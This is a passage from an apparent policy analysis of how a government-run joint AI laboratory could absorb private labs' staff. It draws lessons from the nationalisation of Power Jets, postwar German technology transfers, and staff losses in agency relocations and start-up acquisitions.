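Compulsion also puts everything under one owner, who can decide which codebase to keep and can give one team's records to another without negotiating over trade secrets. Speed is a weaker argument for compulsion. The legal transfer may take days, but a hostile takeover could delay teaching by months if the engineers answer only the questions they are asked.

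If a government uses compulsion, it should take the shares and leave the company in place at first. The engineers would then keep the same employer, contract and colleagues, and would stay unless they decided to leave. If the government took only the assets, American staff would have to sign new contracts to stay.

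## Government takeovers of industrial research teams, 1944 to the 1950s

In 1944 the British government bought the shares of Power Jets, the company that developed the country's first jet engine, and kept its factory, its staff and two of its directors. Within two years the engine's inventor and most of his senior engineers had left because the government had stopped them from building engines.

### A private company living on public money

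Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, set up Power Jets in January 1936 with two former RAF pilots and a small investment firm. His first engine ran in April 1937, but the company was nearly out of money until 30 June 1939, when a test impressed the Air Ministry's director of scientific research. After that the state paid for everything. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, a doctoral thesis based on ministry and company files, puts public spending on Power Jets at about £1.3 million by the end of 1943. That was over sixty times what private investors had contributed.

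An aircraft with a Whittle engine first flew on 15 May 1941. By then the ministry had asked other companies to make the engine in quantity. The car maker Rover took on much of the work and quarreled with Power Jets over who controlled the design. One of Rover's engineers, Adrian Lombard, drew up a simpler layout, which Whittle resented. Early in 1943 Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet factory, and Lombard stayed in charge of his design. It became the Derwent engine, which raised the speed of the Meteor, Britain's first jet fighter, from 415 to 470 miles per hour. Lombard's change of employer caused no visible loss, presumably because Rolls-Royce wanted him to finish the same engine.

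The ministry shared Whittle's work with other firms too. De Havilland had full access to Power Jets' data and, with help from government scientists, got its own engine running in under two years. From 1941 the companies compared problems and solutions in a joint committee, and agreed to postpone patent disputes until after the war. In October 1941 Britain flew a dismantled engine, a full set of drawings for the next model and some Power Jets engineers to General Electric in Massachusetts. General Electric had its own version running on 18 April 1942. It already had some of the hardest skills because it made turbo-superchargers, whose blades have to survive the heat of a piston engine's exhaust.

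When the government came to buy Power Jets, then, several other companies already had its designs and much of its experience.

### Buying the company

The minister of aircraft production, Sir Stafford Cripps, thought the public should own what it had paid for. He also wanted a national research center for the new engines. Lord Sherwood, a junior air minister, told the House of Lords that wartime shortages of labor and materials ruled out building a new center (Hansard, 1944). Power Jets was the obvious substitute, since private investors had put in about £20,000 and the government over £1 million.

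In April 1943 Whittle urged Cripps to nationalize the whole gas turbine industry, arguing that only Power Jets' shareholders had risked any money of their own. Cripps nationalized only Power Jets and left its rivals in private hands.

Cripps had nearly all the bargaining power because the state already owned the company's factory at Whetstone, in Leicestershire. If the directors refused to sell, he would take back the factory, direct the workers to a new government company under wartime powers, and leave Power Jets with little besides its patents. According to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a chronology on a website about Whittle, the ministry also refused arbitration. The directors gave in, and the shareholders received £135,563 10s., according to *Power Jets* in Grace's Guide. This was about a tenth of what the government had already spent.

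Whittle's two co-founders got about £46,800 each, and the outside investors got just over three times what they had invested. Whittle gave up his own shares, though a royal commission later awarded him £100,000. One member of Parliament claimed that many of the smaller shareholders thought the terms unfair, and asked what would happen to a shareholder who was a prisoner of the Japanese. Cripps answered that this was "a matter of company law" (Hansard, 26 April).

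Governments could get a similar hold over a private lab by buying chips for it and keeping ownership of them, which would cost far less than buying a company at Anthropic's present price. The hold would be weaker in peacetime, because Cripps could also direct workers to jobs during the war. A lab with other investors and other suppliers of computing could decline the chips.

### From building engines to studying them

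The state company opened on 28 April 1944 as Power Jets (Research and Development) Ltd. It absorbed the turbine scientists of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, the government's main aviation research center. Some of them were as unhappy about the merger as the Power Jets staff were. William Hawthorne, one of the Farnborough group, still called the merger "a great tragedy" in a lecture more than thirty years later.

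In other respects the government treated its new company well. Two of Whittle's co-founders kept seats on the seven-member board, alongside some of the best engineers in the country. The staff grew from 1,086 to 1,327 in the first year, and the company planned to enlarge its factory by half. In his written instructions, Cripps also allowed the company to design prototypes and make small batches of engines, "so as to carry development up to the production stage."

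The private companies objected to this last power. Whittle wanted Power Jets to develop each new engine until it was ready for production and hand the finished design to a manufacturer. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland threatened to stop cooperating. Nahum thinks they resented a subsidized competitor, but also that they had become good at designing engines themselves and could not accept outside direction. Rolls-Royce's Nene ran in October 1944, six months after the project began, and was then the most powerful jet engine in the world.

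Cripps had left the ministry before the argument came to a head. John Wilmot, who became minister after Labour won the 1945 election, turned the company into a civil service laboratory, the National Gas Turbine Establishment, which formally took over on 1 July 1946. It would do research and leave industry to make the engines.

### Who left, and what they said

Whittle resigned on 22 January 1946, saying he "disagreed with the policy required of and imposed on the company," as quoted in the New Zealand newspaper Press (1946). In April, 16 engineers also resigned. (The Whittle website dates their resignations to January, but Parliament and the newspapers discussed them as news in mid-April.) Four more engineers and four draftsmen then left, according to the Evening Star's *More Resignations* (1946).

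With Whittle, that makes 25 people, or under 2% of the 1,327 staff recorded a year earlier. The takeover would have met a target of keeping 95% of employees, but most of those employees had never designed an engine. At the start of 1941, when the first flight engine was nearly ready, Power Jets had only 144 full-time staff, including people on loan. Sixteen senior members of that original team may well have been most of its designers. A week after the resignations, the aviation writer Colston Shepherd wrote in *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry* (1946) that most of Whittle's fellow engineers had gone and that the research officials had stayed.

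Wilmot explained his decision to the House of Commons on 15 April (Hansard, 1946). Aircraft companies designed and built aircraft while government laboratories supplied the basic science, and he wanted the same arrangement for engines. Industry also had large factories that it could expand quickly in another war. He regretted the departures but was confident of finding replacements.

The engineers blamed their resignations on the ban on building engines. One told the Sunday Dispatch that the team had promising designs that would now probably never "see the light of day" (reprinted in the Chronicle as *Jet Engine Experts Resign*, 1946). The chief mechanical designer was quoted in the Daily Mail as saying, "The whole thing has been rigged by the aircraft industry" (*Jet Experts Want to See Their Engines Made*, Papers Past). Others complained of having to work by official forms and circulars.

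Civil service employment also seems to have put people off. D. N. Walker, one of the 16, said the later group resigned after an announcement that this was a good time to leave for anyone who did not want to become a civil servant. When an opposition member asked Wilmot what salaries he had offered, he could not say without notice. The jobs may not have looked very secure either. According to Hansard, another member had claimed in March that 40% of Farnborough's staff had been declared redundant.

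The minister and the engineers agreed that the state had stopped its own company, Power Jets, from making engines, and disagreed mainly about whose interests this served. The files support the engineers' claim that other companies had pressed for the restriction. But Power Jets might not have done better if the government had resisted, because by 1946 the company was trying to lead an industry that had overtaken it.

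Few of those who left Power Jets went to its rivals. The Daily Herald's aviation correspondent reported that only two of the 16 would stay in the aircraft industry, while the rest had taken jobs on turbines for surface transport. Bob Feilden, who had run the tests of Whittle's first flight engine, left Power Jets in 1946 and joined Ruston and Hornsby, a diesel engine maker in Lincoln. The managing director's son had been attached to Whittle's team. *Geoffrey Bertram Robert Feilden CBE* (Bray and Moulton, 2005) describes how Feilden recruited a small group from Power Jets and elsewhere to build an industrial turbine that could start within a minute. The prototype ran in 1949, and the turbine went into production in 1952. It was still in production 37 years later, when it and its successors were working in 75 countries.

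The National Gas Turbine Establishment was supposed to cover this field too. On 3 April, twelve days before Wilmot's statement, another minister had told the Commons that its responsibilities included turbines for power stations (Hansard). But Feilden's group wanted to work on a machine from the first sketch until it reached the customer, and Ruston would let them do that.

### What the state lost and the industry kept

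The government lost most of the people who could design and build a complete engine. It kept the patents, the test equipment and the Farnborough scientists. The new establishment did useful work on components for 36 years, until Farnborough absorbed it in 1982. Its staff shared their results with industry through reports and meetings, and left decisions about whole engines to others. It more or less did its job as a research center, but it could no longer have been a country's only source of engines.

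British industry lost very little, because Rolls-Royce and de Havilland had their own designs and teams. Power Jets' last engine, the W2/700, was also of some use to them. The Power Jets team thought it was their best, according to the Science Museum Group's *Power jets (Whittle) W2/700 Turbojet engine, with starter motor*, but it never went into production. According to Grace's Guide, Rolls-Royce used its aerodynamic design for the Derwent V, the engine that took a Meteor to a world speed record of 606 miles per hour in 1945. Nahum judges that British jet engines had a significant technical lead over their competitors after the war.

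Feilden, one of Whittle's admirers, gave a different account in *Obituary* (1996), describing official indifference until the first flights in 1941 and an unusually close-knit team. Nahum thinks officials were, if anything, too indulgent and should have moved the work to established engine companies sooner. He relies heavily on the files of officials who found Whittle exhausting, so he may underrate Power Jets. But he also interviewed Feilden, who described two of the directors as "not even amateurs" and the idea of Power Jets at the center of the postwar industry as an illusion.

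Either way, Britain could withstand the resignations because other companies could do the same work. If Cripps had followed Whittle's advice and nationalized all the jet engine makers, and a later minister had then confined them to research, Britain might have lost its jet industry. A joint AI laboratory with a legal monopoly would face a similar risk, because no other company could do its work if its engineers resigned. MAGIC's founders would probably also change what the engineers do, since they want to replace today's training methods. Engineers who joined to train large models might see this change as Whittle's team saw the order to stick to research, however good the reasons for it.

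### Copying Germany's documents

During the takeover of Power Jets, the Allies were planning a much larger transfer of know-how out of Germany. From 1945, American and British teams, many made up of experts on loan from industry, toured German factories and laboratories. They interviewed staff, collected samples and photographed millions of pages of documents. The main American agency in Germany for this work was the Field Information Agency, Technical (FIAT). The US Commerce Department then sold copies of the reports cheaply to anyone.

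This program moved enormous quantities of paper and microfilm until the Americans stopped copying in 1947, but it moved hardly any Germans, and its investigators often had only days at a site. The historian Douglas O'Reagan argues in *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019) that the results fell well short of the hopes. Like Collins's laser builders, companies found it hard to use the documents without help from people who had done the work. In O'Reagan's account, the disappointment helped persuade businesses and governments that know-how was separate from patents and blueprints, and that they would have to pay for it separately.

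John Gimbel, an earlier historian of the program, was more impressed by its size. In *Science, Technology, and Reparations* (1990), he suggested that the Soviet Union's estimate of $10 billion for what the Western powers took might not have been far wrong. The two views can be reconciled because Gimbel was asking what Germany had lost, and a trade secret can lose its value to the owner as soon as rivals might read it, even if they can't use it. A private lab could suffer the same loss if a government filed its training recipes carelessly, even if the joint laboratory never trained a good model from them.

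American companies did better when somebody brought home a machine. Jack Mullin, a US Army Signal Corps officer, shipped two German tape recorders to California in pieces, with 50 reels of tape. He rebuilt them, improved the electronics and demonstrated them in 1946. Ampex, a small maker of electric motors, sold its first professional recorder two years later. Ampex had a working example, and Mullin could explain it because he had taken the machines apart and knew how good they could sound.

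The US Bureau of Mines used both German records and a handful of German specialists to build a plant in Missouri that made liquid fuel from coal. The plant opened in 1949 and worked, so the transfer succeeded. But the investment failed because the fuel could not compete with cheap oil, and the government closed the plant in 1953. A joint laboratory that took six years to reproduce a method might also find that the method worked but could not compete with the alternatives.

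### The Soviet removal of specialists

Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet soldiers and officials went to the homes of German engineers and scientists across the Soviet zone and told them they would be working in the Soviet Union. Within days, trains had carried off about 2,500 specialists and some 4,000 relatives, often with their furniture. Machines, instruments and half-finished prototypes followed. Allied agreements banned weapons work in Germany, and the Soviet authorities wanted to continue it where their allies could not see it.

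The best-known group worked on the V-2, the rocket that Germany had fired at London and Antwerp. Wernher von Braun and most of his senior colleagues had gone to the Americans, so the Soviet Union got mainly less senior people, led by Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance specialist. But Soviet engineers already knew a good deal before the trains left, because they had spent more than a year in Germany rebuilding V-2s and tracking down parts alongside German staff.

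In October and November 1947, Soviet and German teams together launched 11 V-2s from a range near the Volga, and about half reached the target area. The Soviet engineer Boris Chertok recalls in his memoirs that after an early rocket strayed badly off course, two of the Germans traced the fault to vibration upsetting a guidance instrument. The R-1, a Soviet-built copy of the V-2, flew successfully in October 1948.

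After that the Germans had less and less to do. The Soviet government kept many of them on an island in Lake Seliger, northwest of Moscow, away from the main design bureau and its test results. Soviet experts reviewed the longer-range missiles that Gröttrup's group designed, but nobody built one. The Soviet engineers wanted to develop their own designs, did not trust foreigners with secrets, and had learned most of what they needed. Gröttrup went home in 1953. The group had been valuable as teachers for about two years but accomplished little in the next five.

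Several hundred engine builders from Junkers and BMW went to a factory near Kuibyshev (now Samara), on the Volga. Their first jet engines came to nothing, partly because the Soviet Union had found a quicker source. In 1946 the British government let it have 25 Rolls-Royce Nene engines, and Nahum notes that Soviet engineers copied the Nene to power the MiG-15 fighter. They eventually built over 39,000 of these engines. They did not need Rolls-Royce's staff because they had a working engine to work from and an industry that already made jets.

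The Soviet air force next wanted very large turboprops, in which a turbine drives a propeller, for a bomber that could reach the United States. No one was selling such engines. The Kuibyshev group worked on them from the late 1940s with Soviet engineers under Nikolai Kuznetsov, who took charge of the factory in 1949. The Tu-95 bomber flew with an early version in November 1952. An engine failure destroyed the aircraft the following spring, but a successor engine, the NK-12, still powers the bomber. Most of the Germans had left by the time the NK-12 entered service, and Kuznetsov's bureau continued the work without them.

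A third group, of aircraft designers, produced a jet bomber that flew in 1952. It never went into production, because a Tupolev design that had flown that spring suited the air force better. As with Gröttrup's missiles, the Germans could do the work, but they were competing with a Soviet bureau that the government had more reason to favor.

### The two Zeiss companies

Carl Zeiss in Jena was probably the most famous maker of optical instruments in the world. American troops reached the town in April 1945 but had to hand it over to the Soviet Union at the start of July. Just before they left, they took about 80 of the company's leading scientists and managers to the American zone, along with a group from Schott, the sister company that made its glass. The slogan in Jena was that the Americans were taking the brain. They also took drawings and a large collection of lenses.

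The Soviet Union got everything else, including thousands of skilled workers. It then took most of the machinery and included roughly 300 Zeiss staff in the removals of October 1946. An early result was the Kiev camera, based on the Contax, a well-known camera from a related company whose Dresden works had been bombed. Engineers at Jena rebuilt the Contax tooling, and the line moved to the Arsenal factory in Kiev together with spare parts and German instructors. The design was already ten years old. Arsenal was making the camera by about 1948 and kept the basic design in production into the 1980s.

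The group in the American zone had no factory and, at first, little to do. In October 1946 its members founded a new company at Oberkochen, in southwest Germany. The company still needed optical glass, and the Schott group did not open its new main works at Mainz until 1952. In 1953, about eight years after the move, the Oberkochen company produced a successful surgical microscope. The Jena company also recovered, although it had lost most of its leaders and machines. The two companies fought over the Zeiss name until 1971 and reunited after the fall of East Germany.

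Neither the leaders nor the workforce alone made up the whole of Zeiss, but each group could rebuild what it lacked, given several years and a country that badly wanted its products. The US government got less from the move than the new company did, because it had moved the people mainly to keep them from the Soviet Union and had no laboratory ready for them. The delay over glass is also a warning that taking over a private lab's researchers would not bring its suppliers of chips, power or data, and that rebuilding those relationships could take longer than settling in the staff.

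### The BMW group in France

France recruited a team of German engineers and let them build a jet engine. Hermann Oestrich had run jet engine development at BMW, which made one of the two German jet engines to reach mass production. He spent the summer of 1945 in American hands in Munich before French officials persuaded him to work for them. He gathered more than a hundred former colleagues at Rickenbach, on Lake Constance in the French zone. The engine, the Atar, was named after their workshop, the Atelier Technique Aéronautique de Rickenbach.

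The group brought its experience and whatever it could reconstruct of BMW's designs. It sent drawings to factories in France, then moved to Decize, in Burgundy, in 1946. Its customer was SNECMA, an engine maker that the French state had nationalized in 1945. The first Atar engine ran in March 1948. Oestrich's team joined SNECMA outright in 1950, and he became the company's technical director. Versions of the Atar powered fighters for decades, including the Mirage III and Mirage F1.

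The Atar was late, however. The Ouragan, France's first jet fighter to be built in numbers, entered service in 1952 with Nene engines made in France under license, and fighters with Atars followed about two years later. France could not have got the Mirage's engine from the Nene license alone, and with only Oestrich's team it would have had few jets of its own to fly in the early 1950s. This supports the order suggested earlier for a joint laboratory, which could run licensed models while its staff learned to train new ones.

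### What the transfers had in common

The dates allow a rough comparison of how long each took to produce something that worked.

| Transfer | What moved | First result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Jets to General Electric, 1941 | An engine, drawings and a few engineers | A copy ran | 6½ months |
| V-2 to the Soviet Union, 1945–46 | Parts, drawings and the less senior staff | A Soviet copy flew | 3 years from the first joint work in Germany |
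| Engine builders to Kuibyshev, 1946 | Several hundred staff, with equipment | A bomber flew with their turboprops | 6 years |
| Contax camera to Kiev, 1946 | Tooling, parts and instructors | The factory was making cameras | About 2 years |
| BMW group to France, 1945 | A team and its leader | A new engine ran | 2½ years |
| Feilden's group to Ruston, 1946 | A few engineers | A new turbine ran | 3 years |

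General Electric was the fastest because it could almost make a jet engine already, so an engine, some drawings and a few visitors were enough. SNECMA had much further to go and needed a whole team that stayed. A joint laboratory with good people from several private labs might be somewhere between the two, and it could find out by asking how much of the work its staff could already do without help.

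In the transfers that worked best, the people who moved were allowed to finish a project. Lombard completed his Derwent at Rolls-Royce, Oestrich his Atar and Feilden his turbine. The new owners of Power Jets and of Gröttrup's rocket group wanted the teams' knowledge but not the products they wanted to build. Gröttrup's case shows that such an owner can still learn a great deal if it has capable engineers of its own working alongside the newcomers at the start. The British establishment had good scientists but no production engineers to take Whittle's place.

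Moving the leader with the team probably helped too, though the evidence is weaker. Oestrich kept his group and led it. Gröttrup also led his, but that made no difference once nobody would build his designs. The workforce at Jena managed without its leaders, but it was making products it had made before.

The quickest cases in the table all copied something that already existed, while new designs took longer. The two new aircraft engines took much longer to reach squadrons than to run for the first time. Training recipes go out of date so quickly that if a joint laboratory needed three years to copy a model, the model would be obsolete by the time it finished.

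### Limits of the comparison

Most of the delay in these cases came from having to find alloys, make tools and build test stands in countries that the war had wrecked. A joint AI laboratory can copy code in an afternoon, and if it has the same kind of chips it can start experiments within weeks. The historical times are therefore probably longer than a joint laboratory would need to get its first result, but they may not be longer than it would need to build a model that improves on the private labs' own.

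Coercion complicates the comparison. The Soviet Union kept several hundred engineers at Kuibyshev for years by not letting them leave. A democratic government could not do this, so their turboprop is poor evidence of what could be achieved by a willing team, which might well have done better. Oestrich's group went to France by choice, but food and work were scarce in Germany. Allied rules also banned German research on jet engines, so engineers who wanted to stay in the field had to go abroad.

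That ban is the closest historical parallel to a legal monopoly on training large AI models, and it helped recruitment, much as supporters of the MAGIC plan would hope a monopoly would. But the Germans had few other offers. Whittle's engineers had a choice of employers in a country at peace, and they could have continued working on aircraft engines at Rolls-Royce or de Havilland. Almost all of the 16 chose to take their skills into a different industry instead. A monopoly would close off jobs at rival AI labs, the equivalent of Rolls-Royce, but not jobs in other industries, the equivalent of Ruston and Hornsby.

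The cases are also the ones that left good records, and historians remember the Atar partly because it succeeded. Many smaller groups of Germans moved to Britain, France and the United States after the war, and little has been written about what some of them achieved. The cases can therefore show which mistakes are possible, but not how likely a new attempt is to succeed.

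## Who leaves when the employer or the location changes

No government has taken over a leading AI lab, so there is no data on how many engineers would leave. The closest evidence comes from start-ups that larger companies bought and from public agencies that governments ordered to move. This evidence also covers less prominent staff, whom most records of the wartime transfers leave out.

### Start-up staff who did not choose their new employer

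Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census Bureau records to follow 230,000 people whose high-tech start-ups were bought between 1990 and 2011. He compared them with people of similar pay, age and sex whom the same buyers hired in the same years. In the first year, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires.

Kim thinks the difference comes from choice. An ordinary hire has chosen to work for the buyer, while most start-up employees hear about a sale only after the founders and investors have agreed to it. To test this, he scored each company by how many of its former staff had gone on to other young firms, and counted a mismatch wherever the start-up scored higher than its buyer. Where there was a mismatch, the first-year gap in departures between acquired workers and ordinary hires was about 50% larger. Mismatch made almost no difference to the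 ordinary hires, presumably because they knew what kind of company they were joining.

A private lab and an institution run by several governments would probably be a worse match than most of Kim's pairs. His 34% still needs adjusting in both directions. It excludes founders, the earliest employees, and the roughly 10% of acquired workers who did not stay with the buyer for at least two quarters. Adding that 10% back brings the first-year loss to about 41%. But his records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, and a buyer has little need for staff who duplicate its own, such as a second payroll department. He found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as other leavers. This is only weak evidence that few were dismissed, because a dismissed engineer can also find work quickly. A joint laboratory that wanted to keep everyone would lose fewer people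 through dismissals.

The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only two years after the purchase. Kim suggests that they may have been waiting for their stock to vest, though he could not see their contracts. Late departures are better for a joint laboratory than early ones because they leave time for teaching, but they could make a failing transfer look successful for its first year.

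### Two research agencies sent to Kansas City

In June 2019 the US Department of Agriculture announced that two research agencies in Washington would move most of their posts to Kansas City. They were the Economic Research Service, which studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which gives out research grants. Staff had about four months to decide. About 75% of those affected declined to move and left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020). Four months after the move, the two agencies had 211 permanent staff between them, about a third of the 644 the department had counted in June.

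GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) reports that internal briefing papers had warned the department that the Economic Research Service would lose 65 to 75% of its staff if it left the Washington area. Yet the department's economic analysis, which claimed savings of $300 million over 15 years, assumed that nobody would leave. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by an association of agricultural economists that the move would instead cost $83 million to $182 million, counting the research that departing staff would no longer do.

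The work suffered less than one might expect from these losses. The Economic Research Service published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020, but kept up the market outlook reports that the law requires. The grants agency's median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. It also lost seven of its eight budget staff and paid another class of grants about two months late. By late 2021, staff numbers and output had largely recovered at both agencies. But 66% of permanent staff at one agency and 79% at the other had been there for two years or less, compared with fewer than 20% at each before the move.

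An organization can lose most of its people and resume its old work in about two years. A steady supply of university-trained economists helped, as did the budget staff a sister agency lent to the grants agency. Even so, officials told GAO that hiring was slow because too few managers were left to make the decisions. GAO's measures were also counts of reports and days, which are a poor guide to quality. A joint laboratory with a legal monopoly would have no sister agency to borrow from, and two years without being able to train a leading model would be a serious setback.

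### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, had to leave London because Britain was leaving the EU. In September 2017, before governments had chosen its new home, EMA surveyed its staff about the 19 countries that had offered to host it. The Center for Biosimilars' *EMA Could Lose a Majority of Its Staff in Post-Brexit Relocation* reports that 92% of staff answered and that 6% were likely to move to the least popular city. EMA expected to keep 81% of its staff in the best case and fewer than 30% in the worst.

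When the European Medicines Agency surveyed its staff about moving to each candidate city, the share willing to go varied widely. The job and the employer would have been the same in every city, so most of that difference must have come from the place. Two months after the agency published the results, EU ministers chose Amsterdam by drawing lots after a tied vote with Milan. The members of a joint laboratory would also bargain over its location, and a compromise site could drive away more staff than anything else they agreed on.

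EMA opened in Amsterdam in March 2019. *EMA Staff Losses Tick Up as Workload Increases* (Brennan, 2019) reported that by October the agency had about 730 people available for work there, roughly 20% fewer than the 900 it had in London. Many of the missing people had been barred from moving. *European drug agency loses 30% of staff in planned move to Amsterdam* (Hawkes, 2018) reported that Dutch employment rules excluded 135 staff on short-term contracts. The 20% drop also understates departures, because the agency was hiring at the same time. EMA's *Annual activity report 2019* (2020) counts 199 departures that year, of which 72 were regular staff and the rest were trainees, temporary workers and experts on loan. The agency recruited 102 regular staff in the same period.

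The agency coped by ranking its work in advance. PharmTech (2018) reports that, based on staff surveys, it expected to keep the 462 full-time-equivalent staff it needed for its most urgent tasks but only 102 for the next category. In 2019 it recommended 66 new human medicines for approval, but its director, Guido Rasi, wrote that most of the work it had suspended before the move was still on hold, including writing guidelines and publishing clinical data. A joint laboratory that protected its current model in the same way would cut research for the next one, and its output would not show the effect until the next model was due.

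These cases do not show exactly why so many more people moved to Amsterdam than to Kansas City. EMA's staff had about 16 months to prepare after ministers chose the city, and the agency organized housing fairs, school presentations and career days for partners. Many could also delay moving. In June 2019, 312 of the 776 remaining staff were still working from London, according to Agence Europe's *European Medicines Agency is having difficulty continuing its activities*. In Washington, the Secretary of Agriculture's team told managers not to collect employees' views on the move. But Washington also has many other federal agencies, and some of the staff transferred to one, while EU officials in London had fewer alternatives.

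### Why a transfer might make an AI engineer leave

Stock is probably the largest difference between AI engineers and these civil servants. An engineer with $4 million of stock that vests evenly over four years earns $1 million for each year she stays. If a takeover pays out all of it at once, she loses that reason to stay and may be able to retire. If the takeover cancels the unvested stock, she loses most of her pay. Replacing the stock with payments on the original vesting dates would preserve the incentive, but a government would have to defend million-dollar payments to its own employees.

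A public pay scale would widen the gap in later years. The laboratory could promise existing staff their old pay and put new recruits on the scale, but that would risk a dispute like JET's. The promise would also expire eventually, and the engineers with the best offers elsewhere would then probably leave first.

Staff who become public servants might also have to sell shares in companies that their work affects, or get permission to publish. Some might not be eligible at all. International organizations often recruit mainly from their member states, and the nine founding members in MacAskill's plan do not include India or China, where many AI researchers at American companies were born. Unless the treaty made exceptions, the laboratory could lose those researchers on the first day even if they wanted to come, much as EMA lost its short-term staff.

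People who would otherwise stay for the pay can leave when an organization's purpose changes, as the Power Jets resignations showed. Some staff at private labs want to build products that many people use, and a laboratory that stopped selling products would no longer appeal to them. Others worry about the dangers of AI and might like their work better in a public institution that was free to go slowly.

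People also leave because their colleagues do. *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) lists the departure of founders among the main influences on whether acquired staff stay, along with forced integration and relocation. Kim adds that many who leave start new companies, some of which compete with the buyer. When a respected researcher leaves to found a company, her former colleagues are the obvious people to recruit.

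### Fifty functions, each known to three people

A lab's departure rate is a poor measure of how much know-how it loses. Suppose that a lab depends on 50 critical functions, such as restarting a failed run or filtering a certain kind of data, and that three people understand each one. If each person leaves independently with probability *p*, the chance that a function loses all three is *p*³. When *p* is 33%, that chance is 3.6%, and the lab would lose about 2 of the 50 functions on average. When *p* is 75%, the chance is 42%, and the lab would lose about 21.

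At the lower rate, another 11 functions would depend on one person. At the higher rate, another 21 would, leaving only 8 that two or more people still understand. Where one expert remained, the laboratory could recover by having that person teach others, provided they stayed long enough and had time.

The result changes a great deal when people leave in groups. If the three people who know a function always stay or leave together, the lab loses the function with probability *p*. The middle column below shows the case where a quarter of the trios decide together and the members of the rest decide separately.

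| Departure rate | Functions lost if everyone decides alone | If a quarter of trios decide together | If all trios decide together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, roughly the fall at EMA | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 33%, start-up staff in their first year | 1.8 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| 75%, the Kansas City move | 21 | 25 | 37.5 |

Group decisions matter most when the departure rate is low. At a 20% departure rate, the lab loses 25 times as many functions if every trio decides together as it does if everyone decides alone. At 75%, it loses less than twice as many. A lab that keeps four-fifths of its staff could therefore lose anywhere from almost none to a fifth of its functions.

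The lab also loses more functions when experts leave at uneven rates. If the experts in half of the functions leave at 50% and those in the other half at 16%, the average is still 33%, but the lab loses more than 3 functions. Uneven rates are more likely, since the best-paid people in Kim's study eventually left at a higher rate than their colleagues.

The example has limits. Real functions differ in importance, and some depend on one person while others are common knowledge. Written records and AI agents might recover some of the lost know-how. The example also treats a function as safe as long as one person who understands it stays, although the people who stay may do worse work without their old colleagues. It mainly helps a planner see what to find out before a transfer, namely who knows each function and whether those people are likely to leave together.

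### Would a ban keep people in the joint laboratory?

Supporters of a legal monopoly can argue that these departure rates are too high to apply to engineers under a ban, because all these people could do similar work elsewhere and the engineers could not. Kim's finding about high earners, who presumably had the best outside offers, gives this some support. If a ban cut the departure rate from 33% to 20%, the expected loss in the example would fall from about 2 functions to fewer than 1.

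Under a ban, engineers could still change industries, as nearly all of the 16 Power Jets engineers did, or work on the smaller models that the law allows. Someone whose stock has vested may not need a job. The ban might also make the work less attractive to people who like competing with other labs and publishing first.

Los Alamos after the war is a partial test of whether staff stay when no other employer offers the same work. Nobody else in the United States was building atomic bombs, yet most of the senior scientists left within months of Japan's surrender. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, went back to teaching in California, Hans Bethe to Cornell and Enrico Fermi to Chicago. The laboratory survived under a new director, Norris Bradbury, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But many of the scientists had come only for the war and had university posts to return to. Most AI engineers would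 not have such posts, so a ban on doing the work elsewhere might be somewhat better at keeping them.

Engineers could also move to a country outside the agreement. MAGIC's planners want a worldwide ban partly to prevent this, but a ban among only MacAskill's founding members would leave China free to recruit. Language, visas, security laws and access to chips would put many people off, but even a few could take enough knowledge with them to matter. The 19 British scientists at Los Alamos brought home enough to help Britain build its own bomb. Each engineer who moved would weaken the joint laboratory as well as strengthen a rival.

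A ban would not keep people who refuse the work on principle. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist with the British mission, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project, and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone else left for that reason. At Google in 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Few people left in either case, but people who share a principle are often friends and may work on the same team, so their departures would tend to fall in the right-hand columns of the table. There would probably be more of these departures if the laboratory turned to military work.

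A monopoly would also make departing staff harder to replace. The agencies in Kansas City recovered by hiring people whom other institutions had trained. Under a ban, the laboratory would have to train every replacement itself. This seems a stronger objection than the claim that engineers would leave in large numbers, which nobody can test in advance. A ban would probably reduce departures, but the laboratory would then depend more heavily on the people it kept.

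A long warning before the ban would give engineers time to leave, as it would before a seizure. But if governments opened the laboratory before the ban, private labs would still be bidding for the same people. Governments could avoid both problems by making job offers, with pay and location already settled, on the day they announced the ban.

### Retention measures with some evidence behind them

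The best-supported way to keep staff is to leave them where they are. EMA's survey is unusually good evidence for this because it asked the same staff about the same job in many cities, although people do not always do what they tell a survey. The Kansas City figures also support it. A joint laboratory that took over labs in San Francisco and London could keep both sites and pay for the extra security and travel. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of sites for MAGIC. Remote work is a weaker substitute for people who handle model weights, though it helped the agencies in Kansas City recruit. The grants agency filled 71 permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022.

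If staff have to move, long notice and a period of overlap seem to help. EMA allowed both, but it did so many other things that nobody can separate their effects. Experience may help as well. Kim found that when the start-up and its buyer were a poor match, each start-up the buyer had previously acquired was associated with a departure rate about 0.9 percentage points lower. Buyers did not learn to avoid poor matches, but they apparently got better at keeping people afterward. A new joint laboratory would have no such experience, so it would benefit from hiring managers who had handled several acquisitions.

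The evidence that moving teams intact protects performance is stronger than the evidence that it prevents departures. Keeping their colleagues and leader probably makes people more willing to come, but it also encourages them to decide together. In the worked example, a trio that always acts as one would have to refuse less than 4% of the time to lose fewer functions than three people who each leave 33% of the time. The example exaggerates this danger, because three separate people who stay may each end up among strangers. Before the transfer, governments should still ask whole teams, and especially their leaders, whether they would come, and should have a second team learn the most important functions.

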